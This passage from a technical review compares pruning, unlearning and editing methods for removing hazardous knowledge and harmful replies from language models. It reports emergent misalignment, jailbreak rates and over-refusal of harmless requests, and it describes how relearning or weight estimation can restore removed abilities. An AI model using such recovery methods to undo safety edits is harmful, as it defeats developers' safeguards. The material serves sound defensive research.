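Orgad and colleagues also applied B-TAP to emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad conduct, such as giving risky financial advice, makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. They deleted the relevant weights before fine-tuning the model on 5,000 examples. The pruned models still learned to give bad advice, but the misconduct spread less to other subjects. Deleting random weights did not reduce this spread. One of the deletions noticeably damaged coding in Qwen2.5-14B, so the method was not always equally selective. The benefit survived later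 training, but that training did not directly teach the broad misconduct.

An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, claimed in its abstract that the compression of harmful abilities into a small set of weights explained emergent misalignment. The current version, *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism, Shared Across Harm Types*, reports that deleting the weights for harmful replies reduces emergent misalignment only occasionally, and treats harmful replies and emergent misalignment as distinct problems.

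### The factual-recall control and retraining

For hazardous knowledge, the most important result is a control experiment in which Orgad and colleagues used B-TAP to prune factual recall. They scored weights on the models' own answers to 1,000 TriviaQA questions and pruned to many levels. In all three models, harmfulness fell roughly in line with factual accuracy, giving a nearly straight line where pruning harmful replies had given a sharply bent curve. B-TAP therefore does not produce the separation seen in the main experiment for every target.

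The team suggests that factual recall depends on low-level language circuits that many other abilities also use. B-TAP's main tests cannot show whether hazardous knowledge is easier to separate from those abilities, because they measure whether a model writes harmful replies, not what it knows about a hazardous subject.

Orgad and colleagues then fine-tuned the original and pruned models on 30 harmful examples. This largely restored the pruned models' ability to write harmful replies. Thirty examples are far too few to teach a model about malware, privacy violations and physical harm, so most of what the pruned models wrote afterwards must have come from knowledge still in their weights.

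However, the recovery was incomplete. This time the researchers used prefilling as well as fine-tuning, and asked another language model to rate, from 1 to 10, how useful each reply would be to a malicious user. The median score for the unpruned models was 9 in all three cases. The pruned models received many more scores between 1 and 4, often because a reply had the right format and vocabulary but no usable detail. StrongREJECT often gave such replies nearly the same score as those from the unpruned models, which suggests that it overestimates recovery. The experiment cannot show whether the missing detail had gone from the weights or would have come back with more training.

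### Pruning Unsafe Tickets

*Pruning Unsafe Tickets* offers a useful comparison because it targets similar behaviour with a different score and far more deletions. Si and colleagues deleted about 3% of each model's weights, at least 3,000 times the share that B-TAP removed. Their best version considers several possible sequences of deletions and keeps those that raise the loss on unsafe replies most while preserving safe ones. The table gives results before and after pruning, with usefulness scored out of 10:

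| Model | Unsafe replies | Harmless requests refused | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 22.8% → 1.17% | 22.7% → 46.0% | 8.07 → 7.13 |
| Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 24.2% → 4.33% | 17.7% → 25.3% | 8.78 → 7.67 |
| Mistral-Small (23B) | 15.8% → 3.83% | 16.3% → 24.3% | 8.90 → 8.06 |
| Gemma-7B | 5.67% → 1.00% | 42.5% → 65.0% | 7.35 → 6.48 |
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | 20.2% → 3.67% | 43.0% → 24.3% | 8.61 → 7.13 |

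This test is deliberately hard because its harmless requests superficially resemble harmful ones. Refusing 46% of the harmless requests is still a serious drawback, and is about twice Mistral-7B's original rate. The fine-tuned Llama model, by contrast, refused fewer harmless requests after pruning, but it also lost the most usefulness.

The measure of unsafe replies never counts a reply containing a stock refusal phrase as unsafe, so it favours models that refuse more often. After pruning, Mistral-7B's refusal rate on the harmful test set rose from 55.7% to 93.2%. Jailbreaks still sometimes worked on the pruned model, although the success rate of one automated attack fell from 54.0% to 21.8%, and that of another from 53.2% to 17.5%.

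Si and colleagues also compared the model's loss on individual words before and after pruning. The loss hardly changed on unsafe prompts, rose substantially on the opening words of unsafe replies, and fell on refusals. They conclude that the model still understands unsafe requests but is less likely to begin answering them. This agrees with B-TAP's results, although a model can predict the words of a request without knowing how to carry it out.

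### Removing memorised text by loss curvature

In their study of memorised text, *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) prune directions instead of single weights. A direction is a pattern of changes to many weights at once, and they remove the directions along which the loss curves least on average.

They begin by running ordinary text through the model and recording two tables for each weight table W. Table A describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and table G does the same for the slopes of the loss at its outputs. The eigenvectors of A and G, which are the main axes of variation in each table, provide a new set of coordinates:

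C = U_Gᵀ W U_A

Each entry C_ij gives the strength of one direction in W, and the product of the two matching eigenvalues, λ_i μ_j, estimates that direction's curvature. Merullo and colleagues keep the highest-curvature directions that together account for 60% of the total curvature, set the other entries of C to zero, and convert the result back into ordinary weights. This generally changes almost every weight in W, so few if any of the final weights are zero.

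Memorised text depends on directions with low curvature, even though a small change can easily disrupt an exact quotation, because the curvature is averaged over all passages. Suppose that 1,000 passages each have a curvature of 100 along a direction that no other passage uses. The average curvature of each direction is then 0.1. A direction that helps with grammar might have a curvature of only 1 on each passage, but its average is also 1 because every passage uses it. Optimal Brain Damage would tend to treat the directions for memorised passages as unimportant for the same reason.

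Merullo and colleagues applied their curvature edit to three of the 32 layers in OLMo-2-7B. The share of memorised training passages that the model could recite exactly fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. On famous quotations that they had not used to choose the settings, the share fell to 16.1%. A competing method, which uses examples of memorised text to learn which weights to delete, left the model able to recite 60% of those quotations. The curvature edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting general text, raising perplexity from 19.04 to 22.84.

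The losses were uneven across different kinds of task:

| Task | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Exact recitation | 3–16% |

On one school maths problem, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as the original model but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. A developer who tested only logical reasoning would have missed this damage.

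The edit reduced accuracy most on rare facts. Accuracy on the names of company chief executives fell by 78% relative to the original model, while accuracy on countries' largest cities changed little. Specialised hazardous facts are probably also rare in training text, so the edit might considerably weaken the model's recall of them. But the edit does not select by subject, so it would presumably also weaken recall of rare facts about harmless chemistry and medicine.

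Merullo and colleagues do not claim to have fully removed the memorised text, and they expect that it could resurface after further training. Changing the prompt's position in a passage was enough to recover some of the text, raising the average number of tokens the edited model reproduced exactly from 6.6 to 13.3.

### Harmful answers and the knowledge behind them

Evidence from B-TAP and *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* suggests that pruning stops a model from producing harmful answers more readily than it removes the knowledge behind them. The strongest evidence is that retraining on 30 examples restored abilities the examples could not have taught. The factual-recall control and Chen and colleagues' weak result from selective pruning on WMDP's cybersecurity questions also support this view.

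Researchers can also find very different sets of weights that affect the same behaviour. Orgad and colleagues removed refusal from Llama in two ways, with similar effects on behaviour, but the two sets of deleted weights overlapped by only 0.02%. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues compared two ways of choosing weights to edit against lying. The choices were almost completely different, yet both raised the average honesty rate, from 63.0% to 84.9% with one and 76.6% with the other. If very different edits can disrupt the same behaviour, a successful deletion does not show that the deleted weights stored the ability. They may only have been one of many things it needed.

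Some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. A model can explain why a request for a weapon is dangerous without knowing how to build one, so we can infer little about technical knowledge from the survival of such explanations. The result of the factual-recall control may also be due to a weakness in the score. Gradient scores can miss the weights that store the facts a model has learned best, and Orgad and colleagues scored the models' own answers, which a model tends to predict with high confidence. B-TAP may therefore have missed those weights and deleted others with a broader role.

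That control also applies to facts of every kind, whereas a developer would want to remove only those about a single subject. The curvature experiments show that an edit can reduce factual recall with little effect on logical reasoning. Knowledge is therefore at least partly separable from some other abilities, but the experiments do not show that facts about one subject can be separated from facts about another.

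For now, a developer should regard B-TAP and similar methods as ways to make harmful answers harder to obtain. They may be useful for a hosted model if the extra refusals are acceptable. They protect an open-weight model much less, because fine-tuning on a few examples may bring most of the harmful answers back.

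## Choosing between pruning, fine-tuning and editing

Fine-tuning and editing are alternatives to pruning for removing a capability from a trained model. Fine-tuning changes the weights gradually by training on a new objective, while editing calculates a change to particular weights and applies it directly.

### Fine-tuning objectives

Most fine-tuning methods minimise a forget term plus a retain term weighted by λ. They differ mainly in the forget term.

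**Gradient ascent** uses the forget loss with its sign reversed:

ℓ = −L_F

Gradient ascent makes the forget text less likely with each training step. The forget loss has no upper limit, so training has no natural stopping point, and the model often collapses. Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, compared twelve weight-changing methods on TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors. When the target was 5% of the invented authors, gradient ascent reduced general usefulness to zero in Llama models with one, three and eight billion weights.

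**Negative preference optimisation (NPO)** limits how far the model moves. Let r be the probability that the model now gives to a forget answer, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. The forget term is the average over the forget set of

ℓ = (2/β) · log(1 + r^β)

where β is a positive constant. The resulting training step is the gradient ascent step multiplied by 2r^β/(1 + r^β). This factor starts at 1 and shrinks as the answer becomes less likely. With β at 0.1, it is still 0.77 when the answer has become 100 times less likely, but only 0.02 when it has become 10²⁰ times less likely. A passage of 100 tokens reaches that point once each token is about 1.6 times less likely, so NPO slows down much sooner on long passages than on short answers.

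**RMU** works on the model's internal activations instead of its predictions. With M(x) for the activations at a chosen layer on text x, its two terms are the averages of

ℓ_forget = ‖M(x) − c·u‖² on forget text

ℓ_retain = ‖M(x) − M_original(x)‖² on retain text

The vector u is a random direction that stays fixed throughout training, and c sets how far along it the activations should go. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) describes a variant, *AdapRMU*, that adjusts c to the size of the activations. The first version of RMU, called CUT, used a more meaningful direction, which Li and colleagues computed by subtracting the model's activations on "You are an expert at" a subject from those on "You are a novice at" it. They found that training only the chosen layer and the two before it was enough.

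### Rank-one edits and the layer Hessian

Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, changes one fact at a time. To find where GPT-2 XL recalls facts, the team first added noise to the subject's name in a prompt, then restored the model's internal signals one by one to see which brought back the right answer. Restoring the signals from the middle feed-forward layers at the last token of the name had the largest early effect.

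ROME treats the outgoing weights W of one such layer as a lookup table. The "key" k is the list of neuron outputs when the model reads the subject's name, and the "value" Wk is what the layer passes on. To change a fact, an engineer averages the key over several short random openings, then searches for a value v that makes the model give the new answer. The edit must make the layer return v for k while changing its outputs on ordinary text as little as possible. The solution is

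Ŵ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

where C = KKᵀ, and K collects the keys from a sample of Wikipedia text. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) derives the same edit as the one that adds the least variance to the layer's output.

C is the same kind of quantity as the layer Hessian in SparseGPT, which Frantar and Alistarh compute as XXᵀ from a layer's inputs. For this layer, those inputs are the keys. *Effective pruning of task-trained recurrent neural networks using noisy fluctuations* (2026) also describes the layer Hessian this way, as the unnormalised covariance of the inputs. Both matrices measure how much changing the weights would change the layer's output on the sample text.

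The Optimal Brain Surgeon adjustment is in fact a special case of the ROME formula. Suppose that k has a 1 in position q and zeros elsewhere, and that the layer should return zero for it. The change to a row of weights w is then

δ = −(w_q / (C⁻¹)_qq) · C⁻¹e_q

which is exactly what Optimal Brain Surgeon does when it deletes weight q. (Using 2C instead of C makes no difference, because the 2 cancels.)

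Pruning is also limited because it can only disconnect neurons or individual weights, while a real key is a pattern across thousands of neurons. ROME can change the response to that pattern and leave each neuron largely usable for other purposes, but it requires the pattern, so someone has to specify the fact.

### From one fact to many

Later methods extend ROME to larger sets of facts. MEMIT, from *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), spreads a batch of edits over several layers and handles about 100 times as many edits as earlier methods. According to *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024), the two methods' objectives differ mainly in that ROME's requires an exact match to the new value, while MEMIT's accepts some error on new facts to limit disturbance to old ones. AlphaEdit goes further in protecting old facts by allowing only changes at right angles to the directions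 used for preserved knowledge, as *ZeroUnlearn* (2026) explains.

To remove a fact with these methods, an engineer usually replaces the answer with a refusal such as "I don't know". Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Editing as Unlearning*, tried this on 40 facts that Llama-2-7B had learned in its original training. They measured the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones, which was 0.82 before editing:

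| Method | Overlap on forgotten facts | Overlap on other facts |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradient difference | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| ROME | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| MEMIT | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.08 | 0.69 |

ROME and MEMIT had broken the model. The earlier *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) similarly found that a long series of single edits with either method increasingly damaged the model's knowledge of other facts. But Li, Wang and colleagues largely fixed the problem by combining five questions into one prompt with a single refusal, which reduced 80 edits to 16. AlphaEdit was less reliable on facts that the model had learned in recent fine-tuning, where overlap on the facts to be kept fell from 1.0 to 0.25.

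Even a successful edit may leave a fact accessible in other ways. MEMIT has to treat "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" as separate facts. Shankar and colleagues cite evidence that facts deleted with ROME or MEMIT remain accessible in the model's internal signals and through rephrased questions. This is a serious problem for hazardous knowledge, because nobody can list every fact and phrasing that might help an attacker.

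### Task vectors and PISCES

Task vectors avoid the need for a list of facts. A developer fine-tunes a copy of the model to become better at the unwanted task, records how each weight changed, and subtracts a multiple of that change from the original:

θ_new = θ − λ(θ_fine-tuned − θ)

If the copy takes only one small training step, subtracting the difference is the same as a step of gradient ascent. After longer training, the difference also includes whatever else the copy learned, such as the format of the examples, and the method has no retain term to filter this out. It can also fail to remove an ability the model has already learned perfectly. The neuron that illustrated deletion at the start has zero loss and zero gradient on the unwanted example, so fine-tuning would change nothing and leave nothing to subtract, although deleting the neuron's second weight removes the ability. *Understanding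 the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) tested task vectors alongside gradient ascent, NPO and RMU, and concluded that the target knowledge often remained.

PISCES, from Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, uses a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that breaks a model's internal signals into a large number of "features", many of which correspond to a recognisable concept. PISCES has four steps:

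1. List the words that each feature makes more or less likely, and select the features whose words match the concept. A person then checks the selection.
2. Break each feed-forward neuron's outgoing weights into features.
3. Choose the neurons in which a selected feature is strong compared with its highest value in any neuron.
4. Replace the selected features in those neurons with zero or a negative value, and convert the result back into weights.

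PISCES edits only some neurons because the autoencoder reconstructs weights imperfectly, and the errors add up. PISCES also depends on the autoencoder having learned the right features. It worked best on concepts with clear features, such as golf and baseball, and less well on uranium, which lacked them. That is discouraging for hazardous subjects, at least with the autoencoders in the study.

### Collateral damage in recent comparisons

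Fan, Wang and colleagues compared twelve fine-tuning methods on WMDP with Llama-3-8B in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, due to appear in February 2027. NPO and RMU reduced accuracy on the hazardous questions to 28% and 27%, close to guessing. But MMLU accuracy was 46% after NPO and 60% after RMU.

The team also asked for written answers and measured the share that implied the correct answer. It fell from 70% to 16% with RMU and to 2% with NPO. NPO's lower figure may partly reflect general damage to the model. On one question, the NPO model repeated a meaningless fragment, and its scores for all four answer options had dropped to similarly low levels. The RMU model's answer was also nonsense, but across the tests RMU did less damage to instruction following and maths.

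*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) gives further evidence that NPO damages knowledge outside its target. After unlearning on biology or cybersecurity alone, NPO models tended to do worse on WMDP's chemistry questions, while RMU models scored close to the original. This shows poor control over what NPO removes, even if a developer might welcome the loss of hazardous chemistry knowledge.

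The ranking of methods depends on what is being removed. Fan, Wang and colleagues tested models on MUSE-Books, a benchmark for forgetting the Harry Potter novels. Models treated with NPO scored 2.1 on knowledge of the books and 55.3 on material they should retain. Those treated with RMU scored 24.4 and 59.6, so RMU removed much less of the target knowledge. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) reports a different failure on the same benchmark, where RMU's score on retained material fell to 14.9. Results evidently depend heavily on settings, so a developer should not assume that RMU's good results on WMDP will carry over.

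For editing, the most useful comparison comes from Gur-Arieh and colleagues, who removed eleven concepts from two models. They tried 100 settings for each combination of method, concept and model, and tested each concept with 50 open questions. ELM, one of the methods in the table, trains a model to answer as if it were a novice. All figures are percentages of the original score:

| Method | Gemma-2-2B: target | Similar subjects | MMLU | Llama-3.1-8B: target | Similar subjects | MMLU |
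|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 16.1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 24.5 | 58.7 | 92.8 |
| AlphaEdit | 24.5 | 40.1 | 57.0 | 73.6 | 77.2 | 80.7 |
| ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 89.3 | 21.2 | 71.1 | 98.2 |
| RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 | 8.3 | 86.7 | 99.3 |
| PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 | 7.7 | 87.6 | 99.4 |

AlphaEdit did well on 40 separate facts but poorly on whole concepts, which suggests that fact-level editing does not scale up to a subject. On Gemma, PISCES clearly outperformed every method except RMU, and on Llama it matched RMU to within the margin of error. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) later compared the two on eight concepts and also found little difference. On Gemma, accuracy on open-ended questions about the target concept was 6.5% with PISCES and 8.2% with RMU. On Llama, it was 5.3% with PISCES and 4.8% with RMU.

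These comparisons do not include pruning. The nearest equivalent is Selective Synaptic Dampening, which Li and colleagues tested on Zephyr-7B in the first version of *The WMDP Benchmark*. It lowered the biology score only from 65.5% to 55.2%, but reduced MMLU from 58.5% to 41.5%. CUT lowered the biology score to 29.3% and kept MMLU at 57.0%. Chen and colleagues' selective pruning of cybersecurity knowledge did less damage to general ability but also removed little of the targeted knowledge. On present evidence, fine-tuning with RMU is much better than pruning at removing hazardous knowledge, as measured by benchmark answers.

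Pruning has a better record on broad skills and behaviours, including coding and harmful replies, but there are alternatives here too. *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention* describes a method that detects activation patterns typical of a skill and makes the model refuse to answer when they appear. In most tests it reduced performance on the target skill by over 80% and on other skills by less than 10%. The method doesn't change the weights, so anyone who has them can turn the check off.

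### Data, compute and inspection

Compute is rarely a major factor in choosing a method for a single edit. Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimate that removing one concept from Llama-3.1-8B takes about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations with PISCES, 1.9 × 10¹⁵ with MEMIT and 1.1 × 10¹⁶ with RMU. A processor that performs 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish even the RMU run in about two minutes. Scoring neurons for pruning on 100,000 tokens each of forget and retain text should take roughly 3 × 10¹⁵ operations, since it needs only forward passes. Fifty rounds of rescoring, however, would take more operations than ten RMU runs.

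These figures leave out a lot of compute. PISCES needs a sparse autoencoder for each feed-forward layer, and training those takes far more compute than the edit. Once the autoencoders are trained, removing ten concepts takes barely more compute than removing one. MEMIT's estimate covers a limited list of facts. An older study, *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024), reports that 10,000 edits took about nine hours on GPT-J, a six-billion-weight model. Every method also needs a search for good settings, which can multiply the compute many times over.

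Fine-tuning and pruning both need forget text, meaning text that represents the hazardous subject. Experts usually have to collect it, so good forget text may be harder to obtain than compute. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) tests synthetic textbooks as a replacement, using RMU and two other fine-tuning methods. PISCES needs little more than a description of the concept to make the edit, though the developer still needs questions to choose its settings.

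| Method | What it needs | Weights it changes | Natural target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, NPO | forget text, usually retain text | potentially all, by small amounts | a body of text or a subject |
| RMU | forget and retain text | three layers | a subject |
| ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit | a list of facts, general text | one or a few weight tables | separate facts |
| Task vectors | forget text | potentially all, by small amounts | a subject or skill |
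| PISCES | a concept, sparse autoencoders | outgoing weights of selected neurons | a concept |
| Pruning | forget and retain text | from under 0.001% to several percent, all set to zero | a skill or behaviour |

An edit can change many weights and still be simple to describe. A ROME edit to GPT-2 XL can alter all of the roughly ten million weights in one weight matrix, but about 8,000 numbers are enough to describe it, all relating to one named fact. Pruning sets weights to zero, so an auditor can easily confirm which ones the developer deleted, but working out what they did is much harder. PISCES is the easiest to inspect because each selected feature comes with a list of words. RMU is the hardest, and *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) points out that its weight changes have no readable meaning.

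### Evidence that fine-tuning hides knowledge

A low score after fine-tuning can come from weakening the neurons that support an answer or from strengthening others that oppose it. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, tried to tell these apart. For each neuron, they multiplied its output h by the rate at which the probability P of the correct answer changes with that output:

A = h · ∂P/∂h

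The value is positive if the neuron supports the answer and negative if it opposes the answer. The team made three-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen models unlearn facts about celebrities until their accuracy on those facts was zero. They then compared how much support had fallen with how much opposition had grown.

Gradient ascent, gradient difference, NPO, RMU and a method that trains models to prefer refusals mostly increased neurons' suppression of the targeted facts much more than they reduced neurons' support for them. Yang and colleagues call the neurons that begin suppressing the facts "spurious unlearning neurons". They found that further training could bring the forgotten facts back. When they added a penalty that discouraged new suppression, the models lost more of the original support and the facts were harder to recover this way.

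Like SNIP's gradient scores, these estimates describe only the effect of a small change. But the penalty's effect on recovery is some independent evidence that the scores reflect something real.

Pruning that only deletes weights can hide knowledge without removing it. It can't create a neuron that suppresses an answer, because it adds no weights and strengthens none, but it can activate one that already exists. Suppose a model's stored knowledge adds 3 to an answer's score, and a refusal neuron would subtract 5 if another neuron didn't keep it at zero. Deleting the weight that keeps it at zero lowers the score from 3 to −2 and leaves the knowledge intact. Something similar probably happened in Orgad and colleagues' experiments, where a few of the deleted weights normally suppressed refusal. Deletion can also hide knowledge by cutting its connection to the model's output.

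Methods that adjust the surviving weights lose even this advantage, because the adjustment can create new opposition. PISCES has the same weakness when it gives a feature a negative value, which makes the edited neurons push against the concept. Yang and colleagues did not test pruning or PISCES. Running their measurement on pruned models would help show how much support each deletion removes.

### Matching the method to the aim

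RMU is the best starting point for lowering a model's ability to answer questions about a hazardous subject. It has the strongest record on WMDP and does not need a list of facts. The developer should test written answers as well as multiple-choice scores, and look closely at neighbouring subjects. NPO's results on MUSE-Books suggest that it is worth trying when the target is a particular body of text, but the developer should check general abilities carefully. There is little reason to use plain gradient ascent except as a baseline. Task vectors are convenient mainly when a model fine-tuned on the unwanted task already exists.

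AlphaEdit suits a short list of specific facts, such as someone's private details, if the developer also tests rephrased and reversed questions. PISCES is attractive when good sparse autoencoders are available and the concept has clear features, especially if an auditor needs to understand the change.

Pruning is most useful for removing a broad skill or a type of behaviour, particularly when the developer wants to change the weights permanently without training. It also makes sense when an auditor needs to verify exactly which weights changed. For hazardous knowledge, it may work better combined with fine-tuning, as it did when Jin and colleagues applied RMU after deleting experts.

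## Designing a test of whether deleted knowledge can return

Deleted knowledge can return by restoration or by relearning. Restoration puts back the original values of the deleted weights, using a copy or an estimate. Relearning means training the edited model until it regains the ability, whether or not the deleted weights return to their old values. A developer has to assess the two separately because they require different defences.

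### Restoring deleted weights

Anyone who has the original model can copy the deleted values back exactly, or just use the original. Pruning therefore protects nothing if an unpruned copy is public, as it is for the Llama and Qwen models in the experiments described so far. A developer who wants protection has to prune before the first release and keep the original secret.

Publishing both versions can also reveal what the developer removed. In *WARP*, Maheri, Cadet and colleagues (2025) compared image classifiers from before and after unlearning and used the differences to identify and partly reconstruct the forgotten images. With a pruned model, the comparison would also show which weights the developer considered most important to the hazardous ability.

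Exact zeros show where weights were deleted, even without the original model for comparison, because training almost never leaves a weight at exactly zero. In *Roots Beneath the Cut*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested whether knowing these locations is enough to restore a deleted ability. They used ConceptPrune to remove 12 kinds of object, one at a time, from the image generator Stable Diffusion v1.5. They then estimated the deleted weights from the surviving ones, without any images or further training. On average, a separate classifier recognised the target object in 92.7% of the original model's images, 8% after pruning and 54% after the estimated weights were inserted. This last figure ranged from 26% for French horns to 80% for starfish.

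The estimates of each weight's size were poor, but more than 70% of the signs were correct, and the signs mattered much more. Zhang and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew which object was missing, and they did not test models with several objects removed. When they filled the deleted positions with small random numbers instead of zeros, the same attack reached only about 11%. But an auditor can then no longer confirm the deletions by looking for zeros.

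No published study appears to have tried estimating a language model's deleted weights from the surviving ones. It could work, because neural networks contain a lot of redundancy. In *Predicting Parameters in Deep Learning*, Denil, Shakibi and colleagues (2013) predicted more than 95% of a network's weights from the rest, in the best case, without losing accuracy. But this result may not carry over, because they trained their networks with the prediction scheme already in place, and capability removal deletes weights because they do something unusual. Estimation is probably also harder when a developer deletes whole neurons, since no weights from the same neuron survive to base it on.

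Freezing the deleted weights, as Le Cun and colleagues did, does not prevent any of this. The freeze is an instruction to the training software and isn't saved with the model, so anyone who trains the model later can leave it out. For example, the unlearning procedure in *The Right to be Forgotten in Pruning* (2025) routinely unfreezes pruned weights and gives them new starting values.

Giving deleted weights new starting values matters most when whole neurons have been deleted. Most current language models use an activation function that outputs zero when its input is zero. If all of a neuron's weights are zero, its output is zero, so the gradients for its outgoing weights are zero. The gradients for its incoming weights are also zero because the outgoing weights are zero. Ordinary training then never changes the neuron's weights, although other neurons may take over its function. A single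 deleted weight in a working neuron, however, can start to change at the first training step. A recovery test should therefore leave deleted weights free to change and include a run in which deleted neurons start from small random values.

### Relearning from hazardous, harmless and mixed data

A relearning test can train the pruned model on text about the removed subject, unrelated text or a mixture, and the choice affects what the result means. If the training text contains the removed facts and the model can then answer questions about them, it may have recovered the facts or learned them afresh. The test still shows what an attacker with that text could achieve.

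Recovery from harmless text is much stronger evidence that the weights kept the knowledge. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, cite an experiment on a model treated with RMU. Unlearning lowered the model's score on WMDP's biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%. Training on five examples from the retain set then raised it to 62.4%, and so few examples cannot have taught the model hundreds of answers.

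Even if training on harmless text fails to bring the knowledge back, the weights may still contain it. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on a few examples from the forget set, or on related text, fully restored the knowledge of unlearned models, while fine-tuning on unrelated text did not. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) describes more thorough tests, which trained the unlearned model on unrelated facts, the retain set and parts of the forget set. Even after training on part of the forget set, the model regained little beyond the facts in that part.

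A mix of hazardous and general text is probably closest to what an attacker would use, since the hazardous text can restore the ability while the general text keeps the rest of the model working. To find out which kind of text caused a recovery, researchers need to train a separate copy of the model on each.

### The held-out recovery test

Deeb and Roger designed a test that uses the removed facts for training without teaching the model the answers it will be tested on:

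1. Collect facts that are independent, so that knowing some of them does not help anyone guess the others.
2. Unlearn all of them.
3. Retrain the edited model on one part of the facts, called T.
4. Test it on the remaining part, called V.

For example, learning that Pac-Man came out in 1980 gives no clue that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975. If a model can say when he became king only after retraining on facts like the Pac-Man date, it must have kept the answer, and the retraining has undone a general suppression of such facts.

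They used four datasets of multiple-choice questions:

| Dataset | Contents | When the model learned the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Years | dates of 20th-century events | original training |
| MMLU | general knowledge, grouped into unrelated categories | original training |
| WMDP-Deduped | biology and cybersecurity questions from WMDP | original training |
| Random Birthdays | invented names with random birth years | fine-tuning just before unlearning |

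Filtering out near-duplicates and questions that test a skill left only 785 of WMDP's 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions. Each run retrained the model on 628 of these and tested it on the other 157. Deeb and Roger used plain text to unlearn the facts, but multiple-choice questions to retrain and test the model.

They tested three methods on Llama 3 8B: RMU, gradient difference and training on wrong answers. They considered only settings that reduced accuracy on retained material by 5% or less, and measured the result as

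recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining

For facts from the original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. On Years, even RMU settings strong enough to cut retain accuracy to 25% left most of the dates recoverable.

The recovery rate somewhat overstates recovery because it includes correct guesses. If the original model scores 60% on four-option questions, random guessing would score 25%, which is a recovery rate of 42%. A rate of 88% means a score of about 53%. This is 79% of the original margin over guessing, so most of the knowledge has still returned.

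Random Birthdays gave a different result. The recovery rate was high for RMU but below 35% for the other two methods. Guessing alone gives at least 25%, so these two methods had apparently removed most of the information. In an early version of the paper, retraining had recovered the facts with these methods too, but some names had accidentally appeared more than once with different birthdays. Deeb and Roger found and corrected the mistake after a reviewer's question.

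Deeb and Roger suspect that facts learned in fine-tuning are more superficial and easier to erase. With only one such dataset, they cannot tell whether the late learning or the randomness of the facts caused the difference. Either way, success on benchmarks such as TOFU, whose facts models also learn in fine-tuning, may not carry over to hazardous knowledge from the original training. This includes the success of Chen and colleagues' selective pruning on TOFU.

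Deeb and Roger also checked that their test can detect knowledge they knew was present. They taught a model random birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by training only the second half, so the first half still held the facts. Accuracy on the targeted birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining brought it back to 83%.

The test requires independent facts, so it cannot measure the loss of a skill such as coding, where practice on some problems helps with others. It could also miss facts that remain in the model but are suppressed separately, for instance in different layers, because recovering some of them would not recover the rest.

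Some newer methods do much better on the test. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applied it to Llama-3.1-8B, using WMDP's cybersecurity questions, on which the original model scored 57.6%. After retraining, a model treated with RMU rose from 28.7% to 54.6%, while one treated with the paper's best method rose only from 25.9% to 31.6%. That method barely lowered the model's MMLU score, from 65.1% to 64.7%. Xiao and colleagues explain that most methods change the strongest patterns in a model's internal signals, which retraining quickly reverses, while theirs changes weaker ones. This explanation is mainly about how slowly retraining reverses the changes, so the low score may reflect resistance to training more than missing information.

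### Four controls

Retraining a model that never had the knowledge shows how much the retraining itself teaches. When Deeb and Roger retrained a model that had never seen the random birthdays, its best score on held-out birthdays was 31.2%. The excess over the 25% expected from guessing may come partly from reporting the best of several runs. They had no such model for the other three datasets, so the 88% result depends on their judgement that the facts are independent.

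Fine-tuning a model on some facts can improve its answers about others, even when the facts look unrelated. Phi-1.5 was released before TOFU existed, so it could not have known anything about TOFU's invented authors. Yet when Feng and colleagues fine-tuned it on questions about some of them, its accuracy on held-out questions improved significantly. The questions evidently share patterns that help a model guess. For hazardous subjects, a model trained on data filtered to remove them can serve as the control, as Phi-1.5 did here.

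The unedited model should receive the same retraining as a control. It may improve because it learns the question format, or get worse because the training is too aggressive, and a comparison with its original score would not account for either effect. Deeb and Roger's recovery rate includes the retrained unedited model's score in its denominator.

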